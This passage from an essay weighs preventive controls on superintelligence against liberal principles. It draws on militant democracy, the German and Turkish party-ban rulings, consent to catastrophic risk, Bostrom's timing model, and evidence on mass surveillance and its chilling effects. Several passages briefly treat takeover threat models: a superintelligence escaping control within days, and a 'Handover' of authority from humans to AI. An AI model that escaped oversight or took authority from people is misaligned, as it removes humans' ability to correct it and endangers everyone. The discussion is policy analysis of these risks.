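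If adopting the monitors were a mistake, it would also be much harder to correct. Popper thought a ruler needs protests as evidence of what is going wrong. People who know that officials can hear them may not protest, and a journalist could not meet a frightened source in private. The monitors would therefore make the mistake harder to discover. Chip inspectors would have no such power over their critics, except those who owned data centers.

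An inspection regime could still lose this advantage. If inspectors had to look at smaller and smaller computers, or question researchers about their ideas, they would come to resemble the officials behind the cameras. The inspectors' legal powers therefore matter at least as much as the purpose of the inspections. A law that covered only sites above a published size, and that lapsed unless a legislature renewed it, would be close to what Popper called piecemeal engineering. Allowing officials to do whatever was necessary to prevent superintelligence would serve the same goal without those limits.

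## Militant democracy and the paradox of tolerance

Even a law with clear limits restricts somebody's freedom, and a free society has to justify that. One justification is militant democracy, the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the freedoms of those who would use them to destroy it. Judges have turned the doctrine into fairly exact tests for banning political parties, which cover how much evidence a government needs and how early it may act. Governments that want to control AI face the same two questions.

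### Popper's neglected condition

In a note to chapter 7 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper describes three ways a free society can defeat itself. If nobody restrains anybody, bullies are free to enslave the meek. If the majority can decide everything, it can choose a tyrant to rule. The third is the paradox of tolerance, in which tolerant people will not defend their society against the intolerant, who then destroy them and tolerance with them.

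People who quote the paradox often leave out the qualification that follows it. Popper says that suppressing intolerant philosophies would be "most unwise" as long as people can answer them with rational argument and public opinion keeps them in check. He wants society to keep the right to use force because the intolerant may refuse to argue, forbid their followers to listen, and teach them to answer arguments with "their fists or pistols".

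Mounk argues in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* that Popper did not advocate censorship and barely returned to the subject. Popper does make suppression conditional on the failure of argument, but at the end of his note he goes further and wants the law to treat incitement to intolerance and persecution as a crime, like incitement to murder. He also does not say who decides when argument has failed. To resolve all three paradoxes, he proposes a government that tolerates everyone who is willing to be tolerant in return and that the public can hold to account, though he warns that no means of controlling a government is infallible.

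### Loewenstein fights fire with fire

Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer of Jewish descent who left for the United States after Hitler came to power, gave militant democracy its name in two articles. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, Loewenstein (1937) argued that fascism had no real program and was only a technique for winning power. Fascists used free speech, elections and parliamentary immunity to make democracy unworkable, while their uniformed private armies frightened ordinary citizens. The Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, had let them do this because they stayed outwardly within the law. Its 1932 ban on political uniforms lasted less than two months.

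Loewenstein thought democracies were again at war, this time at home. They had survived the First World War by temporarily suspending constitutional principles, and he wanted them to make every possible effort now, "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

Loewenstein (1937), in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, surveyed the laws that European democracies had already passed to ban private armies and subversive parties, punish false rumors and insults to democratic institutions, and keep extremists out of the civil service. He wanted every democracy fighting fascism to have a political police, and acknowledged that the countries that had set one up were following the example of dictatorships.

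Loewenstein's examples had mixed outcomes. Finland used the same laws against communists and then against the fascist movement that had demanded them, and it remained a democracy. Czechoslovakia let its government dissolve any party it considered dangerous, subject to a court's final decision, but Germany dismembered the country. Loewenstein praised Estonia for "the preservation of democracy by undemocratic methods" and believed that its one-party government was temporary, but Estonia still had no legal opposition parties when Soviet troops occupied it in 1940. He knew that such measures could be abused, since he also described how the Austrian chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss banned extremists of all kinds in 1933 and crushed the law-abiding Socialists a year later.

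### Rawls's narrower rule

The American philosopher John Rawls set much stricter limits on suppressing the intolerant. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), he argues that an intolerant sect may not complain when others refuse to tolerate it, because people can complain only about violations of principles they accept themselves. But this does not give others a right to suppress the sect. They may restrict its freedom only when they believe, "sincerely and with reason", that their own security and free institutions are in danger.

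Rawls expects most intolerant groups to become tolerant under a stable constitution, because people who benefit from liberty tend to become attached to it. But this takes time, and a sect might start out so strong, or grow so fast, that free institutions could not win it over. Rawls calls this a "practical dilemma which philosophy alone cannot resolve".

Rawls also holds that a government may limit freedom of conscience to protect public order only if the harm is "reasonably certain or imminent", and that it must show this by reasoning everyone can accept. Thomas Aquinas defended executing heretics by arguing that corrupting the faith is worse than forging money, which rulers already punished with death. Rawls objects that the comparison rests on dogma, so no experience could count against it. He is gentler with John Locke, who would not tolerate atheists because he thought they could not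 be trusted to keep the bonds of society, a mistaken prediction that experience could correct.

### The German party cases

West Germany's 1949 constitution allows its Federal Constitutional Court to ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. The court has banned two parties. In 1952 it dissolved the Socialist Reich Party, a neo-Nazi group that had won 11 percent of the vote in Lower Saxony. In 1956 it dissolved the Communist Party, which had won 2.2 percent in the previous federal election. The judges held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future.

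The court dropped this rule when the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, tried to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) called a party ban "the sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one" a democracy has against its organized enemies. The judges found that the NPD wanted an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans and was working systematically towards it. But a ban also required "specific and weighty indications" that the party might succeed, and the judges found none.

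The Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) gives the reasons for not banning the party. The NPD had fewer than 6,000 members, had never kept a lasting place in any state parliament, and could find no coalition partners. It intimidated people in some places, but the judges left that to the police and the criminal law. *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* (2018), a commentary on the case, treats the requirement of "potentiality", that a party must have some prospect of achieving its aims before it can be banned, as the start of a new approach.

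The new test is harder to apply early on. The Nazi party won 2.6 percent in the 1928 federal election, and Hitler was chancellor less than five years later. The NPD won 4.3 percent in 1969 and then spent thirty-five years without a seat in any state or federal parliament. A judge who looked only at vote shares would have banned the NPD and not the Nazis. The procedure is also slow, since the Communist case lasted nearly five years, about as long as the Nazis took to get from 2.6 percent to the chancellery.

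### How early may a state act?

Turkey's Welfare Party, known as Refah, was much closer to power than the NPD. It had the most seats in parliament, and Quimbee's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) v. Turkey* cites a 1997 poll projecting that it might win 67 percent in the next general election. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved the party in January 1998 for opposing the secular state.

In *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban on the party. It reasoned that a state need not wait until a party has seized power and begun to dismantle democracy, provided the danger is sufficiently established and imminent. According to ICNL's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey*, three of the seven judges on an earlier panel thought the ban disproportionate, but all seventeen judges who heard the case in 2003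 upheld it.

The ban did not keep the movement out of power for long. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a former Refah mayor of Istanbul, had led a new party to victory three months before the final judgment. People who think the judges were right can point to his later treatment of courts and newspapers, though their opponents can answer that banning his old party did not prevent it.

Rawls and the two courts would all ask about the same five conditions, but they set different standards.

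| Condition | Rawls | German court, 2017 | European court, 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim or effect | The group threatens other people's security or liberty | The party works systematically against human dignity, democracy or the rule of law | The party has undemocratic aims or uses unlawful means |
| Chance of success | Others have good reason to feel endangered | Success is at least possible | Judges weigh it with the other circumstances |
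| Imminence | Harm is reasonably certain or imminent | No specific danger need exist yet | Danger is established and imminent, but the party need not be in power |
| Proportion | Only the intolerant lose freedom, and only to protect equal liberty | No separate test | The effects of a ban must not be out of proportion to the threat |
| Who decides | People using evidence that everyone can accept | Only the Constitutional Court | National courts, with later review in Strasbourg |

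### Would AI control meet these conditions?

Rawls and the judges were writing about sects and parties. Applying their conditions to AI is an extrapolation they might have rejected.

A party that wants a dictatorship usually reveals its aim in speeches and pamphlets. AI companies also publish their aims, but these are things like curing diseases. Some openly want to build superintelligence, which is a destructive aim only if superintelligence would be destructive. A government would therefore have to show that harm is likely, using experiments on existing systems and forecasts about later ones. Evidence can correct such forecasts, which makes them more like Locke's claim about atheists than Aquinas's dogma about heresy. But Locke was wrong, and his example shows how confidently an intelligent person can predict a danger that does not exist.

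The German court's distinction between holding a view and organizing to carry it out applies fairly well to AI. A company that assembles 100,000 chips to train a superintelligence is preparing to act, whereas an engineer who writes an essay in favor of superintelligence is expressing an opinion. By this standard, limits on large training runs are easier to defend than the draft treaty's restrictions on research.

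Requiring a real chance of success would protect most people. A student with one gaming computer has no real chance of building a superintelligence, just as the NPD had no real chance of taking over Germany. For a large company, a court would have to consider two probabilities. Suppose it thinks the company has a 50 percent chance of building a superintelligence within five years, and that such a system would have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The combined risk is 5 percent. If the evidence were specific enough, that would probably satisfy the German judges, who ask only whether success is possible, but it would not meet Rawls's demand that harm be reasonably certain. Much of the disagreement about AI is about which of these standards should apply when the possible harm is extinction.

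Imminence is the hardest condition to apply to AI. Voters who regret supporting an extremist party may get another election, but they could not vote out a superintelligence that had escaped control, and there might be only days between clear evidence and disaster. By analogy with Refah, a state should not have to wait until the dangerous system exists. It makes more sense to judge imminence by how soon it will be too late to prevent the harm. A government that can close a data center within a week can wait for better evidence than one that must first spend three years in court, as the Bundesrat did with the NPD. So governments might prepare powers that work quickly and hold off using them until late, although a later ruler would inherit those powers, as with Bostrom's unused surveillance system.

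Universal surveillance most clearly fails the test of proportionality. Rawls would restrict the liberty only of people who threaten the liberty of others. Making everyone wear a camera would take away the privacy of eight billion people, nearly all of whom threaten nobody. Defenders can answer that a quarantine also confines healthy people, because doctors cannot always tell who is infected. That may be a good argument for surveillance in some emergencies, but it is a public health argument, and militant democracy does not strengthen it. Inspecting the owners of large computing clusters comes much closer to what Rawls allows.

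Judicial review would require big changes to some proposals. In Germany, officials may not act against a party's existence until the Constitutional Court has ruled, and the country accepts some danger in the meantime for the sake of political freedom. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could forbid a kind of research for thirty days without a council vote. A government that feared extinction would not wait years for a judgment, but it could let officials stop a training run at once and make them justify the order to a judge within days, much as police must after an arrest.

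The judge would still have to understand the evidence. Shearmur notes that ordinary citizens are often in a poor position to assess expert theories, and most judges would be too. They would depend on specialists, many of whom work for the companies or for groups that want to stop those companies. Some of the evidence would also be secret. In the NPD case the court accepted documents with passages blacked out to protect informants, and a government could plausibly ask to do the same if its evidence explained how to make a weapon.

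### Companies and machines are not parties

Most AI developers don't want to abolish democracy. They answer their critics in public, and some ask for regulation. In Rawls's terms, they have kept their right to complain. By Popper's condition, suppressing them would be unwise as long as argument and public opinion can restrain them. The paradox of tolerance therefore fits them poorly. Popper's paradox of freedom fits better, because it requires only someone strong enough to dominate others when unrestrained, even if that person is not an enemy of freedom. A superintelligence could be in that position whatever its makers intended.

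In another respect, restricting AI is easier to justify than banning a political party. Courts set strict tests for party bans because a ban takes a choice away from voters. An AI system has no political rights, and a company barred from training one loses a product. Governments already keep new medicines off the market until the manufacturer shows that they are safe, without having to prove that the manufacturer is an enemy of the constitution. Limits on very large training runs may need no stronger justification. The stricter tests become relevant when controls affect citizens directly, for instance when officials search homes, read messages or forbid research.

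Loewenstein conceded that governments had rarely managed to suppress an idea for long. Germany outlawed socialist organizations from 1878 to 1890, but the Social Democrats came back. He thought fascism was easier to stop because it was a technique, and a government could take away the uniforms and private armies it depended on. Inspectors can find and remove chips in much the same way, but the knowledge of how to train an AI, like socialism, is harder to suppress.

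### Who names the enemy?

Critics of militant democracy object that whoever decides who counts as an enemy of democracy holds arbitrary power and may be the real danger. I-CONnect's *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy* points out that most of the doctrine's techniques give governments considerable power to restrict associations and assume that the government is benevolent. It adds that the main threat to American and European democracy today is slow erosion, often by legal means. A government eroding democracy this way would find a law against democracy's enemies useful.

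Others find fault with Loewenstein's original idea. The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?* argues that he never gave it a systematic moral justification and that his phrase "authoritarian democracy" contradicts itself. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, argues that the doctrine contains a kind of conservatism that can harm democracy. According to e-flux Conversations' *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US*, the idea also had influence in Washington during the Second World War, when the government interned Japanese Americans.

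An AI law would give officials the same power. An official who can declare a system too dangerous can use that power to punish a company that has annoyed the president, or can approve a more dangerous system that belongs to a friend. Outsiders would find this harder to detect than a biased party ban, because anybody can read a party's program, but few people can test an unreleased model.

Defenders reply that the power need not belong to the government. Schupmann lists three basic features of the doctrine: limits on political rights, parts of the constitution that nobody may amend, and a constitutional court with final authority. The German cases give this reply some support. The Bundesrat had to persuade judges it did not control, and they refused to ban a party whose aims they condemned. *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* (Theil, 2017) explains that an earlier attempt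 to ban the NPD collapsed in 2003, chiefly because the domestic intelligence agency had informants high up in the party. The court does not let the state rely on evidence it helped to produce. A similar rule for AI would stop inspectors from citing dangerous behavior that their own agents had built into a model.

Independent courts do not always prevent abuse. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved a series of parties, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against several of those bans only years later. Refah waited five years for a final ruling. Still, Turkey was subject to a court that its government did not control. A world authority over AI would have no such court unless its founders created one, and the United States and China, which would each hold a veto under the draft treaty, would have to agree to obey it.

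## The same charge turned against AI developers

AI companies do not answer to a world court either. They hope to build machines that would change how everyone lives, and several of their leaders have said the attempt might kill everyone. Some critics conclude that the people building superintelligence are the real utopians, and that a ban would protect everyone else from them.

### "A form of tyranny"

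Torres had long accused longtermists of using the prospect of a vast future to justify terrible means. In September 2026, Torres wrote in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their systems, and that they promise democracy only after superintelligence arrives. Torres calls this "a form of tyranny". In 2016, Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI planned to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board. According to Torres, OpenAI never did so, and most of its board members are current or former executives.

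Torres also argues that every utopia leaves somebody out, and that this one leaves out humanity. Amodei promises "a renaissance of liberal democracy and human rights" if Western companies build superintelligence the right way, and has written that it might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". In October Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us.

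An Anthropic slide that came out in litigation described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is several years old, so it is poor evidence of what the company wants now. Lovely's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) quotes Amodei's answer to a report that many at Anthropic want to give superintelligent systems some decision-making power. Amodei denied wanting to "surrender human free will" and said he had always written that "legitimate democratic processes" must govern AI. But Lovely also objects that "no one voted for this", and Amodei's good intentions do not answer that objection.

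Torres attributes the leaders' motives to "TESCREAL", an acronym for a cluster of ideologies ranging from transhumanism to longtermism. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative, and some developers may just want money or fear that a rival will get there first. The case against the race doesn't depend on the label. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) makes that case with hardly any discussion of ideology. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, helped propose a single multinational consortium to develop advanced AI in 2023, but now wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. He points out that Altman has repeatedly called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, yet says OpenAI is "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. Miotti thinks it is in no country's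 interest for anyone, including itself, to build something that could overpower its security forces.

Besides utopian blueprints, Popper criticized historicism, the belief that history follows a course people can foretell. He thought it discouraged people from trying to change anything. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses today's technology "prophets" of something similar, because they present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, doubts that the prophecy will come true. He thinks people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning the race care less about the damage they do on the way. Berlin had the same worry about utopians. Developers would probably be right to answer that if one company stopped, the others would carry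 on, but that is a reason for all of them to stop together.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a bridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse, and this driver at least asks first. Torres imagines a fertilizer company in Toronto announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America, and expects the authorities would rush to arrest its chief executive.

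Torres says that Amodei puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 25 percent and Musk puts it at 20, and quotes Altman as saying AI will "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world". But Amodei's 25 percent, given in 2025, was for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Altman made his remark in 2015, and added that in the meantime there would be great companies.

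The argument from consent holds even if the risk of catastrophe is much smaller. Airliner safety rules require designers to limit each kind of failure that could destroy the plane to about one in a billion flight hours, and this requirement is not generally considered utopian.

Some principles of international law point to the same conclusion. NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* lists due diligence, the prevention of harm across borders and the protection of life. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an obligation to regulate AI. The classic case concerned a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and timber in Washington State. In 1941 a tribunal held that no state may permit its territory to be used in a way that causes such damage, provided that the case is serious and there is "clear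 and convincing evidence" of the injury. That condition makes the rule hard to apply to superintelligence, which has not injured anyone yet. A chief executive's guess about extinction is an admission of sorts, but it doesn't measure the harm.

Strict consent would also forbid far too much, including driving, since pedestrians never agreed to let strangers drive past them at fifty miles an hour. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accepts that asking everyone on Earth would amount to a blanket prohibition, which "even I might say is a bit much". He would settle for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. But a majority cannot consent on behalf of the people it outvotes, and small children cannot consent at all, so he is really asking for authorization by some fair procedure, which developers also lack.

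Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, supports a similar condition in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. In 2025, he and more than 800 other prominent people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is widespread public consent and a scientific consensus that it can be developed safely. Browne contrasts AI developers with the physicists of 1945, who had all but ruled out igniting the atmosphere before they tested their bomb. Leading AI scientists now say nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. His comparison is fair about the calculation, but the physicists did not have public consent either, since nobody asked the people of New Mexico.

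### What pollsters asked

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults conducted between September 24 and 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Another 27 percent answered "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Thirty-nine percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, which may be less welcome to supporters of a ban.

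The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports an earlier poll about superintelligence itself. In it, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the unregulated status quo. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and its president, Max Tegmark, overstated the result when he announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", since a person can reject unregulated development and still want America to win the race.

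These polls make it hard for developers to claim public backing. They don't show that Americans want a permanent ban or would accept its drawbacks, since "too fast" is a complaint about speed. Americans are also only about 4 percent of the people Häggström wants to ask.

### Companies have no police

Defenders of the industry can reply that "tyranny" is the wrong word for private invention. Companies like OpenAI cannot conscript anyone or close a newspaper. Torres can denounce the company in print and refuse to use its products, while such dissent would have been dangerous under any of the regimes Popper was writing about. Developers also often change their products when customers complain.

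This refutes the literal accusation of tyranny, but it does little to answer the argument from consent, because customers cannot opt out of a risk to everyone. Hayek recognized the general problem in *The Road to Serfdom*, where he wrote that banning certain poisonous substances is fully compatible with competition, and that factory smoke does not stay on the owner's land. He thought such cases needed some substitute for the market.

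Companies might restrain themselves, and several have promised to. Senator Bernie Sanders's office lists pledges by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely, along with a similar 2023 pledge by Anthropic. The office complains that no company has taken meaningful steps to back up its pledge. Each company also decides for itself when its condition has been met.

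A ban could also put superintelligence in worse hands. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, asks how anyone could prove it safe without first building it. According to Marketing AI Institute's summary, he argues that a ban lasting until someone has that proof would require an officially approved place to build it, run by governments that already have armies and police. Ball calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". In a debate with Ball, recounted in *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, Tegmark answered that companies should have to demonstrate safety themselves, as drug makers do. But drug makers can begin with a few volunteers, and nobody knows how to run a small trial of something that might escape. Ball's objection to a government laboratory is serious, but it does not explain why companies should run the same experiment.

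### When most people are wrong

Majorities have often misjudged new technology. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought in vitro fertilization was against God's will. Less than a decade later, after Louise Brown became the first baby born through it, Gallup found that most approved of it. If a vote had settled the matter in 1969, many couples would have stayed childless because other people were uncomfortable with the procedure.

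Part of Torres's evidence is that the public dislikes low-quality AI videos and articles, and that AI is unpopular among artists and journalists. Torres predicts that voters would probably end the whole enterprise. But many people's dislike of chatbots is not a good reason to take them away from those who find them useful, and Berlin or Popper would have objected to a majority that tried.

But fertility treatment mainly affected people who had chosen it, whereas an escaped superintelligence would endanger everyone. People who refuse to let others put them at risk are not imposing a taste on a minority, even if they misjudge the risk. The objection therefore limits what a ban may cover, but it does not rule out a ban on superintelligence. The objection also applies to Häggström's own test, because a majority that wrongly voted to go ahead would risk the lives of everyone who voted against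 it.

### 170,000 deaths a day

A halt also harms people who never agreed to it. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, many from conditions that a well-behaved superintelligence might cure. He sees building it as less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If the launch went well, he assumes, everybody would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 percent a year, and could expect another 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007). If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

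(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 percent. Bostrom then allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time. In that version, when the initial risk is low it is usually best to launch at once. Higher risks justify waiting, though typically for less than ten years unless the risk is very high and research is slow.

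Average life expectancy can rise even when everyone will probably die. With a 90 percent risk that everyone dies immediately, it still rises from 40 years to 140. Häggström thinks ordinary people would turn down a thousand-year life if it came with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and he is appalled that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a surgeon normally gets from the patient. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that its stance, which counts only people now alive, is correct or the one he would endorse all things considered.

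Delaying superintelligence would still mean losing people it could have saved. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of humanity. Counting only deaths among people now alive, a year's halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points. This standard is demanding because it assumes that superintelligence would end death for everyone on its first day. Effective drug combinations for HIV arrived in 1996, but years later most of the Africans who needed them still could not get them. Medical research would also continue during a halt, using existing AI systems. The true threshold is therefore probably well below 0.8 points, and on moderate estimates of the danger, a short halt that produced real progress on safety would easily meet it.

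A long halt is harder to justify. On the same generous assumption, a fifty-year halt would mean about 3.1 billion deaths, so it would have to remove a risk of nearly 40 percent to be justified. Yudkowsky, who thinks doom almost certain, would accept such a halt. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should not, unless they count future generations or think superintelligence would save far fewer people. Popper's rule against sacrificing one generation for the next would then favor the developers.

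The law already makes some patients wait. In 2007 a federal appeals court in Washington held that terminally ill people had no constitutional right to drugs the regulator had not yet approved. Congress thought this too harsh and in 2018 gave them access to some of those drugs. The case for making people wait is stronger with superintelligence, because it could endanger everyone, while a dying patient who takes an untested drug risks only their own life. But people who die waiting for superintelligence lose just as much as those who die waiting for a drug, and a government that halts its development owes them a serious effort to end the halt.

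### Wanting the same thing later

Many advocates of a halt, including Yudkowsky and Soares, hope that somebody will build superintelligence eventually. Bostrom notes that these two suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Thomas Larsen and four others to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so". A developer could fairly say that such people share the developers' goal and disagree only about the timing.

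That is a good answer to anyone who calls the developers' goal utopian while sharing it, but a weak argument against the halt, since a person may want a bridge to open and still want an engineer to inspect it first. It matters whether anyone asks the public before the halt ends. The call that Browne signed requires public consent as well as scientific agreement. The draft treaty's suggested conditions for ending its ban are mostly about alignment, so a small group of experts and officials could lift the ban and impose the same future a few decades later.

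AI developers would still need people's consent even if they could prove that their systems were safe. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) describes an engineer at an AI laboratory who expects human authority to disappear after superintelligence arrives and prefers that to extinction. Teslo calls this transfer of power "Handover". People might be safe and well provided for, but they would have little say in how the world was run, and their grandchildren might have no way to reverse the decision.

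## What surveillance and emergency powers have done in practice

Nobody has yet given machines control of the world, but governments have often taken exceptional powers to counter grave dangers, and researchers have studied some of the results. Defenders of preventive control expect such powers to work and to be used only for their intended purpose, while critics doubt both.

### A whole country's phone records

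After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts could start a search only from a number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. They could then trace calls from that number to others, up to three steps away. If each number had exchanged calls with a hundred others, three steps would take in about a million numbers.

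The public learned of the program in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked classified documents. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could read the secret files, spent months examining it. The board's chairman told Congress that the program had shown "only minimal value" (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). The board found no threat to the United States where the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Mostly they provided extra leads on people investigators already knew about, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection.

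The board's majority thought the government had to show that such a power works, but two of the five members opposed ending the program. Its supporters could argue that attacks are rare, so the program may be worth keeping even if it has not yet stopped one. However, its value is hard to test without a real attack. The board did not reject all surveillance, and later in 2014 it found that a program aimed at particular foreigners abroad had been valuable.

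The board found no deliberate misuse of the phone records, which gives some support to people who trust careful rules. But the government had stretched the law a long way. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Government lawyers persuaded a secret court, which heard only their side, that this covered the phone records of the entire nation. The board rejected that reading. A year after its report, the board still listed its advice to end the program as not implemented (Common Dreams, 2015). Congress stopped the bulk collection later in 2015, about fourteen years after it began. Voters could not have asked for this before they knew the program existed, and they found out only because Snowden broke the law.

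### Eight thousand plotters among eight billion people

The NSA got so little from so many records partly because terrorists are rare. Bostrom's estimate of one undeterrable attacker per million people implies 8,000 attackers in a population of 8 billion. A worldwide monitoring system that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag about 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for every attacker.

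| Share of innocent people wrongly flagged | Innocent people accused | Innocent people per plotter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01 percent | 800,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001 percent | 8,000 | 1 |

Bostrom expected a frightened public to accept a hundred innocent prisoners per plotter. Even that ratio requires an error rate of about 0.01 percent over the whole period the monitor runs. If the monitor judged everyone once a day and its mistakes were independent, staying within that limit for a year would allow only about one false alarm in 3.65 million daily judgments.

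If human officers reviewed the 8 million false alarms and cleared 99 out of every 100, only 80,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion, or ten per plotter. But the officers would be watching the same video as the machine and might make some of the same mistakes. Protecting the innocent also means missing more plotters. If the system missed one plotter in ten and each of those 800 people killed a million others, a tenth of humanity would die.

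The NSA tried something like this on a smaller scale with SKYNET, a program that used the phone records of 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate who had links to terrorism (Hussain 2026, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*). Slides leaked by Snowden gave false alarm rates of 0.008 to 0.18 percent, at settings where the program missed half the couriers it was looking for. Among 55 million people, those rates would mean 4,400 to 99,000 false suspects. The lower rate is close to what Bostrom's ratio requires, but analysts had only a handful of known couriers to test the program on. Anyone training a system to recognize people who want to end civilization would have even fewer examples.

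The arithmetic also depends on a government wanting to clear the people it has wrongly accused. In Xinjiang, in western China, a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform links people's identity cards to their physical features and looks for signs of supposed unreliability. A leaked official bulletin reported that in one week of June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, about one in 400 of its roughly ten million inhabitants. Very few of them can have been planning mass murder, but the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and arrested another 706.

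### Cameras and protests in China

Surveillance seems to work much better against protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest in China with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras, and departments that had bought more AI later hired fewer officers.

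The researchers used the weather to test whether the technology then reduced unrest. Officials bought it where they expected trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would have been misleading. Some weather conditions make protests more likely, and the same conditions led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already accumulated more facial-recognition AI. AI bought for other government purposes had no such effect. "It suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest," Beraja says in MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*.

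Censorship could distort the records of unrest, although purchases rose by similar amounts after protests, public demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. Beraja and colleagues also do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Still, the result should worry anyone who hopes to use surveillance only against the apocalyptic residual. A protest needs many people to gather in public, so cameras can weaken it just by keeping the less determined at home. Cameras are no deterrent to a lone attacker who expects to die and who may do nothing unusual until the last day. A system that officials buy to stop such attackers will therefore work better against protesters.

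The technology also spreads. Within two years of winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company was producing about 49 percent more software, some of it for commercial customers. Such a contract also tripled the likelihood that the company would start exporting.

### What people stop reading

People may change their behavior even when officials do nothing with the information they collect. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for this effect on Wikipedia. He counted the monthly views, from January 2012 to August 2014, of 48 articles that were legal to read but covered subjects the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack".

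Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before Snowden's disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards. In Penney's statistical model, the immediate drop was over 30 percent, or just under 25 percent without the article on Hamas, whose readership had jumped during two conflicts in Gaza. Views of the remaining articles had been growing by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and shrank by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

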